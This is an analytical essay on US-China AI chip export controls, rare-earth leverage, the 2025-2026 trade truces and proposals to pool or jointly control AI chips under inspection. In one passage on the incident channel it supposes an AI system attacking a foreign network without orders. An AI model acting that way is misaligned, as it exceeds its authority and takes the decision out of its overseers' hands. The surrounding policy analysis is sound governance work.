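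The United States revised its chip controls several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, at first restricted chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China for another year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

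China's most effective reply came in April 2025, when it responded to tariffs rather than the chip controls by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) recounts how this requirement held up shipments and threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May. Washington retaliated by restricting the software that Chinese firms use to design chips. It lifted that restriction after talks in London, and in July it told Nvidia that it would license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets.

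The two governments went further that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced that goods made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would review orders case by case if the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. This was the closest either government came to tying minerals to an AI arms race. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks after the Chinese announcement, he and President Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea.

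Under the deal, China suspended the October rules for a year and kept the April licensing system, though it promised longer-lasting licences for some buyers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described these terms more generously, saying that China would "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed mineral controls. It also said that China would stop retaliating against American chip companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that the United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed the subsidiaries rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Both sides had suspended their strongest measures for a fixed period, and either could reinstate them.

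### Nvidia's sales after the truce

Five weeks after Busan, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 by the measure the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but would now consider each application on its merits. The exporter had to certify that American customers had enough of the product and that making it for China would not use up foundry capacity those customers needed. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also required that the buyer have adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

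In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it receives the controlled chips. The requirement dated from 2023, but Quartz (2026) reported uncertainty about whether Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence.

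Trump hosted Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026. They extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and left tariffs, minerals and chips for later talks. American officials complained that China was still delivering fewer rare earths than it had promised (ChinaTechNews.com, *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). The White House said only that the two countries were working to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China could evidently ration the supply without ending the truce, much as Schelling recommended cutting aid a little at a time.

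### The rule on overseas data centers

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, BIS released a new rule on remote access to supercomputing. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

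The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. The requirement does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

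Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) describes the 90 days as a grace period for pending chip sales, but the official text gives it to data centers.) Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

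A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

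That limit is low for training. At a typical 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than five years to reach the regulators' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting the same number abroad would now be well over the limit. Splitting the work among several data centers would not avoid the limit if they are networked to share resources and work as one, because BIS then counts them together.

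BIS justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It feared that Chinese companies could use the computing to train AI for designing weapons, spying through computer networks and spreading disinformation. Although BIS is part of the Commerce Department, it said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had publicly disagreed with Lutnick about chip restrictions. American policy must be hard for Beijing to predict, because it depends partly on which officials the president listens to.

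China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day. The summit still went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The leaders put off the question of the tariff truce until the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the leaders agreed on AI

At the Washington summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both published statements saying so, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, not only for systems that outperform people. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence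 dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. A government could therefore stay silent about a serious accident and still claim to have kept the agreement.

The Shenzhen agreement was more substantial. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes beyond an understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

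The two governments can check hardly any of this. Each can see whether the other comes to meetings and answers the incident line. American inspectors would need to study the software that China's commanders use to find out whether a human approves every major Chinese military action, and that software is among the most sensitive military information. Engineers could also remove the approval step after the inspectors left. A government could easily keep the promise in form only, by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommends.

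If an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent retaliation, provided the other side believed it. This would help with the problem Fearon called private information. It would do little for the commitment problem, because neither agreement limits chips, data centers or the training of new models. Bessent said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out anything that might "drift toward global governance", which would presumably include joint control of chips.

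### What each side's hold achieved

China's leverage over rare earths worked quickly. Within four months of the April 2025 licensing rules, the United States had lifted its restrictions on design software and allowed H20 sales to China again. By November it had also suspended the subsidiaries rule. Lutnick's remark about magnets is good evidence that the United States made at least the H20 decision in exchange for minerals. But Nvidia had also been lobbying for that decision, and an official who has just reversed a security policy may prefer to present the reversal as part of a bargain. The later H200 decision is harder to attribute to Chinese pressure, because China has shown little interest in buying the chip.

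The American chip controls took effect more slowly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence, according to Bessent. The controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese developers and limited their computing power, though they didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model on chips that the first version of the controls allowed.

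Mutual dependence also seems to have restrained the trade measures. The October 2025 controls would have given Beijing a say over factories on every continent, and the threatened tariff would have stopped much of the trade between the two countries. Both governments backed away within weeks. The restraint was only partial, since the United States introduced the rule on data centers during the truce, even though it knew China could restrict mineral exports. Perhaps it thought it could now withstand another shortage, or that China would not give up the truce over rented computing. In early December 2026, with the truce due to expire in January, it was too soon to tell.

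None of this restrained AI development. The threat of a cut-off can deter racing only if a country can protect its supply by holding back, and here neither country could. Chinese companies face the chip controls however cautious they are about AI, and American manufacturers would have needed rare-earth licences in April 2025 even if every American laboratory had stopped training new models. Neither government has offered to lift its controls in exchange for slower AI development, and the terms of the truce dealt with tariffs, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. We therefore can't learn from this episode whether a conditional threat would work, but it does suggest that, without agreed grounds for a cut-off, governments will use one in whatever dispute is most pressing.

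Another difference, which the racing test helps to explain, is that China's hold on rare earths is better suited to a short trade dispute and America's hold on chips to a long technological race. The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals at only $170 million in 2024. Far more arrives inside magnets and finished products, but the metals are cheap and don't spoil, so an army could afford to store several years' supply. An equivalent reserve of AI chips would cost China many billions of dollars and be out of date before it was needed. But a rare-earth shortage can stop a car factory within weeks, while data centers keep running without new chips.

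### The American argument over selling chips

Some American officials and executives argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to buy enough to become addicted to American technology. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. A company that has written its programs for CUDA must adapt them, and often retrain its engineers, before it can use another maker's chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls had given the Chinese market to local rivals such as Huawei. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero. Each chip sold to China also earns Nvidia money for research and takes a sale from a Chinese maker.

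Opponents reply that an AI chip works equally well for a shopping website and a military laboratory, and that China's government can make its companies help its armed forces. Chinese developers also lack chips more than anything else, as Liang's complaint suggests. On this view, the United States would give China more computing power now in return for influence it might never get to use.

The opponents have the better argument on chip sales, because a ban on further sales would leave China with every chip it had already bought. Dependence on CUDA software doesn't change this, because programs already installed in China would also keep running. The threat of a ban would only become serious over several years, as the chips wore out or became outdated. Sales might still be worthwhile if they kept China from developing its own chip industry, but there is little sign of that. Bessent reported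 a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed it to China's determination to build its own chips.

When a customer rents chips instead of buying them, the data center's owner can lock the customer out in minutes, and the customer has no stockpile of computing to fall back on. Chips rented in Malaysia would therefore give a government a much more credible threat of cut-off than chips sold to Shenzhen. American policy in 2026 instead made H200 sales easier in January and renting harder in November.

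There are still reasonable arguments for the November rule. A lockout would depend on data center owners in other countries, who might not want to lose the business. A customer could also keep any model it had trained on the rented chips, so cutting off access after the training run would come too late. The rule requires licences instead of banning the service, so BIS could in principle approve rentals on condition that the owner monitors them and ends them if the customer starts military work. The US government would still make all the decisions, but China's access would at least depend on how it used the computing.

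### How using a hold weakens it

China wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the following year its Made in China 2025 plan called for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. So American controls did not start the policy, just as worries about trade may not have started Göring's search for German iron ore. But the controls gave private companies a reason to go along with the policy. In 2024 the state added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to the fund. In 2025 regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, claiming it might contain hidden controls, and Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centers that received state money.

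A simple calculation shows why a hold tends to weaken once a government uses it, and why a truce may not restore it. Suppose that using Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's costs a company *A* more each year, and that losing its supply of Nvidia chips would cost it *L*. If it puts the chance of a cut-off in any year at *p*, it should switch when

*pL* > *A*.

Let *A* be 20 and *L* be 200, in invented units, so that the company switches once *p* is above 10%.

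| Stage | Chance of a cut-off | Expected loss from staying with Nvidia | Extra cost of Chinese chips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 2% | 4 | 20 | Nvidia |
| After repeated controls | 25% | 50 | 20 | Chinese chips |
| Truce, if Chinese chips have not improved | 8% | 16 | 20 | Nvidia |
| Truce, after Chinese makers have learned from the extra sales | 8% | 16 | 10 | Chinese chips |

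The last two rows differ only in what happened to the Chinese industry. Companies that switched to Chinese chips because they feared losing supply gave Chinese chipmakers money and experience, and the resulting better chips made switching back unattractive. This could explain the weak demand for the H200, although Chinese government orders to buy domestic chips would have had the same effect. If the calculation is roughly right, the United States cannot regain its leverage just by allowing sales again. It would also have to persuade buyers that supply was much safer than before, which is difficult after changing its policy so often.

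The same thing is happening to China's minerals. After China held back rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and, over most of a decade, reduced China's share of Japan's supply from about 90% to about 60%. The American response to the shortage of 2025 was faster and more expensive. That July the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the owner of Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram, about twice the market price, for its main magnet metals for ten years. Without such a guarantee, China could ruin a new producer by flooding the market. MP Materials also agreed to build a second magnet factory, due to open in 2028. In early 2026 the administration announced a minerals stockpile of about $12 billion, and it has been organising friendly countries into a group called Pax Silica to secure supplies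 of minerals and chips.

Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, will take longer to replace because almost all the refining is in China. No company produced separated dysprosium on a commercial scale outside China until Lynas did in May 2025. But replacing Chinese rare earths mostly requires building more plants that use known chemistry, whereas replacing foreign chips requires China to master EUV lithography and the other technologies behind advanced chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the United States may stop depending on Chinese minerals before China can do without foreign chips. Beijing would then have less to threaten Washington with, and Washington would have less reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for secure supplies.

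## Proposals to pool chip supply and AI laboratories

The American chip controls never gave China a way to regain its supply by showing restraint on AI. Several writers have proposed pools that would reward restraint, but they disagree about who should belong. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, and Belfield, in a plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, would have the United States and its allies supply chips to countries that follow safety rules. The United States has already gathered many of these allies into a looser group, Pax Silica. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would have the two rivals share a laboratory. An older proposal, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would have states build a joint project in stages. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*,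 want middle powers to build a project without the United States or China.

| Scheme | Who holds the chips | Who can stop their use | What a defector loses | Does the rival have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Each member | Its own government; suppliers can stop only new deliveries | New chips, software and shared benefits | Not at first |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Each member | The same | New chips | Only if it joins and passes inspection |
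| Pax Silica | Companies and governments, as before | Each government, under its own laws | Nothing specified | No |
| American–Chinese laboratory | The laboratory | Whoever hosts the computers | Future models and the partner's researchers | Yes |
| CERN for AI | The joint project | Whoever hosts the computers | Its investment and a place in later stages | Yes, if rivals join |
| Middle-power project | The members | The members that host the computers; Washington can stop new deliveries | Shared models and computing | No |

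The allied schemes are easier to set up because their members already control the supply chain and mostly trust each other. But China, the country those members most want to restrain, would start outside the pool, so the threat of expulsion would not deter it.

### Chips in return for safety rules

O'Keefe's title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at home to prevent catastrophes. They would share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and work together to keep non-members from developing high-risk systems. Their leverage would come from the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of that chain's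 value.

An international organisation would set the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections. Members would also assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, which sets standards against money laundering. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to advanced chips and software.

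The Secure Chips Agreement borrows its central rule from the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that accept safeguards. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had found it compliant. Belfield would begin with a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, because only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

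### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica is the only scheme in the table that exists, and it requires the least of its members. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed its declaration by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, however, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

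MeriTalk reports that the State Department describes the group as organising partners around "shared strategic assets" such as computing power, silicon and minerals. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, however, puts nothing under common ownership or management. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It sets up no joint body, inspections or penalties. A government could ignore the text without breaking a rule, and Bean notes that critics have called the group non-binding.

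On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and proposed five working groups. Enforcement stays with national governments. The signatories do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which are home to TSMC and ASML, the two companies that would matter most in a cut-off.

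None of this gives China a reason to hold back, because the declarations offer it nothing that it could lose by racing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, is therefore fair, though hostile, when it calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

### How much expulsion would hurt

An expelled country would keep its installed chips, but Belfield points out that they would soon be out of date. By Belfield's figures, the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between 2022 and 2030, or slightly more than triple every year. If a country could just manage the largest run when it was expelled, then with the same chips and training time it could manage a run about a third the size of the largest after one year, a tenth after two and a thirtieth after three.

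Expulsion is a real penalty, but an expelled country's chips fall behind only because everyone else keeps buying better ones. If the members had agreed to stop increasing the size of training runs, an expelled country could match them indefinitely with the chips it had, and could overtake them by training for longer. The threat of expulsion therefore works much better for enforcing rules about how members develop AI, such as safety tests, than for enforcing a halt to larger training runs.

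Shared benefits create another problem, because O'Keefe warns that a member could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Some of the other benefits O'Keefe suggests would be safer. Subsidised access to a model that runs in another country, like rented computing, is easy to cut off, so a member that receives its benefits this way has more to lose by leaving.

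These schemes would also do little to restrain the United States, the member best able to race. O'Keefe hopes that formal procedures would check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but concedes that governments may go easy on their own leading companies and find it even harder to regulate AI they develop themselves. If Washington insisted on building advanced AI alone, Belfield thinks its allies could withhold chips, talent and energy and start a joint project without it. This would at least slow the American project. But East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts they could replace that protection.

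China's place in these plans is uncertain. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile than the present controls because it would offer China a path to advanced chips in return for verifiable assurances. Such a conditional offer has been missing since 2022. Yet Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, and writes that the agreement would still keep China from competing at the frontier. Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept inspections if they did not expect to get the chips.

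O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit countries that aren't democracies, but thinks China's absence would seriously weaken Chips for Peace if China learned to make its own advanced chips. By then, expulsion would hurt China much less, so the other members would have more leverage if they offered it membership while it still needed their chips. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment from Harvard on O'Keefe's plan, warns that excluded countries could form a rival coalition. It recommends inviting countries that may not be like-minded but could become technologically independent, which describes China better than any other country.

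### A laboratory for two rivals

Goldstein and Salib argue that because software costs almost nothing to copy, the leading country could give its best model to the other, and neither would then be ahead. They prefer sharing to disarmament because both countries could keep the medical and economic benefits of AI. But a simple promise to share would not be believable, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

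Goldstein and Salib therefore propose to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would hire the best researchers from both countries at the highest pay. Information leaks, normally a problem between competing companies, would be an advantage here because they would keep the two countries level. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two governments would also split inference compute (the computing used to run finished models) roughly equally.

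Shared staff would make a secret project harder to run, because the project would need equally good researchers and their colleagues in the joint laboratory might notice them leaving. Shared computers would help because a chip in the joint laboratory is not available for secret work, so the benefit depends on how many chips each country contributes. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce an October 2025 count by Epoch AI of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The count covers only the clusters in Epoch's data, but it is enough for a rough illustration. The table shows, in thousands of H100-equivalents, what would happen if both countries contributed the same share.

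| Share contributed | Joint laboratory | Left in the United States | Left in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 655 | 540 | 116 |
| 80% | 1,048 | 216 | 46 |
| 95% | 1,245 | 54 | 12 |

If each country contributed half of its AI chips to the joint laboratory, the United States could still run a secret project more than four fifths as large. If each contributed 95%, the largest possible secret project would be about 4% as large. So the laboratory would need nearly all of both countries' AI chips to be reassuring, and it would have to rent computing back to the businesses that now depend on those chips.

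Even that might not be enough, because a secret project could improve on the shared model instead of starting from scratch. Each country could then be sure of not falling far behind, but it could not rule out that the other had a secret lead.

The equal split of inference compute would be hard for the United States to accept. If it applied to all the compute in Epoch's count, each country would get 655,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States would give up almost 40% of what it had. Giving up that much makes sense only if the American government would rather end the race than stay ahead in it.

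A CERN for AI would require a smaller commitment at first. European countries founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and they decided on each larger machine separately. Rivals could likewise pay for a modest computing cluster, see whether everyone kept to the rules, and only then build a bigger one, so a partner that was cheated early would lose little. Belfield, who applies the same idea to an allied project, adds that the more the partners invest together, the less likely any of them is to be hiding a project of similar size.

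The early stages would reveal very little, however. Abecassis and colleagues put expected 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China. A $5 billion contribution from each side to the first stage would be less than 2% of the American total and about 5% of the Chinese total. A first stage of this size could show that the two governments can work together, but not what they are doing with the rest of their computers.

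### Belfield's objection and a reply

Belfield considers a joint American–Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals worked together on CERN and the International Space Station, but that scientific work had little military importance. Frontier AI has great military importance, so cooperation would be much harder and the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptable.

Belfield prefers a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies, similar to the program that built the F-35 fighter. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The American government would make the decisions, although allies could object or withdraw. Belfield expects such a project to have enough of a lead to take its time over safety. It might also worry China less than a purely American project, because a surprise attack would be harder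 to prepare with several governments involved. The project could send China edited results of its safety tests and might even allow inspections.

Goldstein and Salib do not discuss Belfield's paper, but their proposal suggests a good reply. Theft is a disaster for a country trying to protect a lead, but if the goal is for neither country to have one, a Chinese researcher who takes the joint model home is taking something China already owns. Goldstein and Salib also share Katzke and Futerman's worry that a lead would tempt the losing side to attack. Allied projects can leak too. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

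The reply works for the shared model but not for everything the researchers would learn while building it. Those skills would help a secret national project. It would also be hard to vet people in a laboratory full of foreign staff as strictly as military projects do, so other governments could steal from it more easily.

Belfield is clearly right that a joint laboratory is not feasible for now. The American government, which requires licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of computing abroad, will not soon merge American and Chinese laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Whether a joint laboratory would be desirable depends mostly on how long an American lead would last and whether China would tolerate that lead. If China is likely to catch up anyway, the United States would give up much less by sharing.

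### Would a third bloc restrain the race?

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues write for what they call "bridge powers", countries that have skilled researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to keep up with frontier AI alone. These countries can depend on American or Chinese AI, which its owners could degrade or withdraw, or they can use less AI and fall behind.

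The proposed alternative to an arms race is a joint project with a few core sites. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They also found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Speed matters because they project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

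The memo argues that the project would give its members more weight in negotiations over AI and prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone. The project would concentrate on reliable AI, and might push other developers in the same direction by competing for researchers who care about safety. But its members would also aim to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, and the memo lists stronger armed forces among the benefits, so the plan as written would add another competitor to the AI race.

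A third competitor would make restraint harder. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for a trust dilemma, restraint is a state's better choice only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. With two rivals, the chance that both will hold back must exceed one in nine. If they decide independently and are equally trustworthy, the chance that each will hold back must exceed one in three. The effect would be small while the third bloc was far behind, because the leaders could ignore it, but they could then ignore its views on safety too.

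The bloc would also depend on American chips, as the memo acknowledges, so Washington could stop it from growing. But American chip companies rely on suppliers in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These countries could refuse to supply either rival unless both accepted inspections, which would probably give them more influence over the race than any model they built themselves. This would take a lot of courage, because they would be threatening the United States, which protects them.

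### A shared data center in a third country

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the joint laboratory's computers would be. A site in either country would give that country's government control of the building, so a third country seems a natural compromise. American think tanks have considered foreign sites for other reasons. CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to preserve the American lead in computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either power.

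The host's police control the gates and its grid supplies the power, regardless of who owns the site under the contract. The host can therefore shut the site down, much as France could withhold uranium from Iran, a part-owner of the Eurodif plant. Physical access also makes it easier to spy on a model or interfere with it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign owners of rented computers could plant vulnerabilities or change a model's behaviour, and they advise bridge powers to rely on such computers as little as possible, though they add that better security in the chips themselves could change this.

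If the host seized the site, it would get the chips, and also the model unless the partners had protected it. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, it could reach the regulators' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 15 days. The largest run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030 is 2,000 times bigger and would take the same chips about 80 years. The seizure would therefore give the host a capable AI program but not a lasting place at the frontier, since the partners would stop sending new chips.

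Losing the model would be worse, because the weights fit on a few disk drives and the partners could never be sure of recovering every copy. Chips that run only with digital keys from all the partners might prevent the host from using the hardware, but they would not help if someone had already copied the weights.

A small host country with no AI industry might have little use for the site itself. The greater danger is that it would let one of the rivals take over, for money, for protection or under pressure. It would probably depend on American security, Chinese trade or both, so the rival with more influence over it would be better placed to take the chips. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centers, but it has signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, so China would hardly regard it as neutral.

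The partners could divide the chips among several hosts, as the American plan of 1946 would have done with uranium plants. With four equal sites, a host that seized one would face partners who already had three times as much computing power. But a copy of the model at every site would give thieves four places to steal it from. Training one model across all four sites would also be slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way, and adds that a spread-out project would be harder to monitor.

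The US government could block any of these sites before construction began. If the Chinese half of the laboratory counted as a Chinese company under the export rule of November 2026, suppliers would need an American licence for every new delivery, even if the computers were on neutral territory.

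## A draft agreement between the United States and China to gather AI chips under inspection

Rivals could also keep their AI chips in data centers at home and share control over what the chips do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a deal, in fifteen articles with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. They believe superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. So they want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think may take decades. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing AI models.

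Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft puts the United States and China in charge.

### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first, and it could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules, but either power could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could immediately change a limit for thirty days. Other countries could join the agreement and might be invited into the Council's debates, but would have no vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, had instead suggested broad representation, but with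 permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI countries.

This is full joint control, because neither power could decide alone how much training to allow or where the chips go. Taiwan complicates the arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

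### How much training would be legal

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |

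These limits are very low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, and regulators have used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a warning level, which is a hundred times the draft's maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, so the draft restricts only their further training.

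A limit on FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After about four years at that rate, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had once taken 10<sup>26</sup>. The draft therefore also bans research on better general training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Medical AI and other specialised work could continue.

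The research ban is probably the hardest part to check, because a new idea for a training method doesn't show up in electricity use. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. But if AI models can do more of this research, inspectors will learn less from tracking people.

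### Moving the chips into declared sites

Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, which are data centers it has reported and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centers could stay where they are, while smaller clusters might have to move. Each country would update its list of chips at least every 90 days, and broken chips would stay on it until inspectors certified their destruction.

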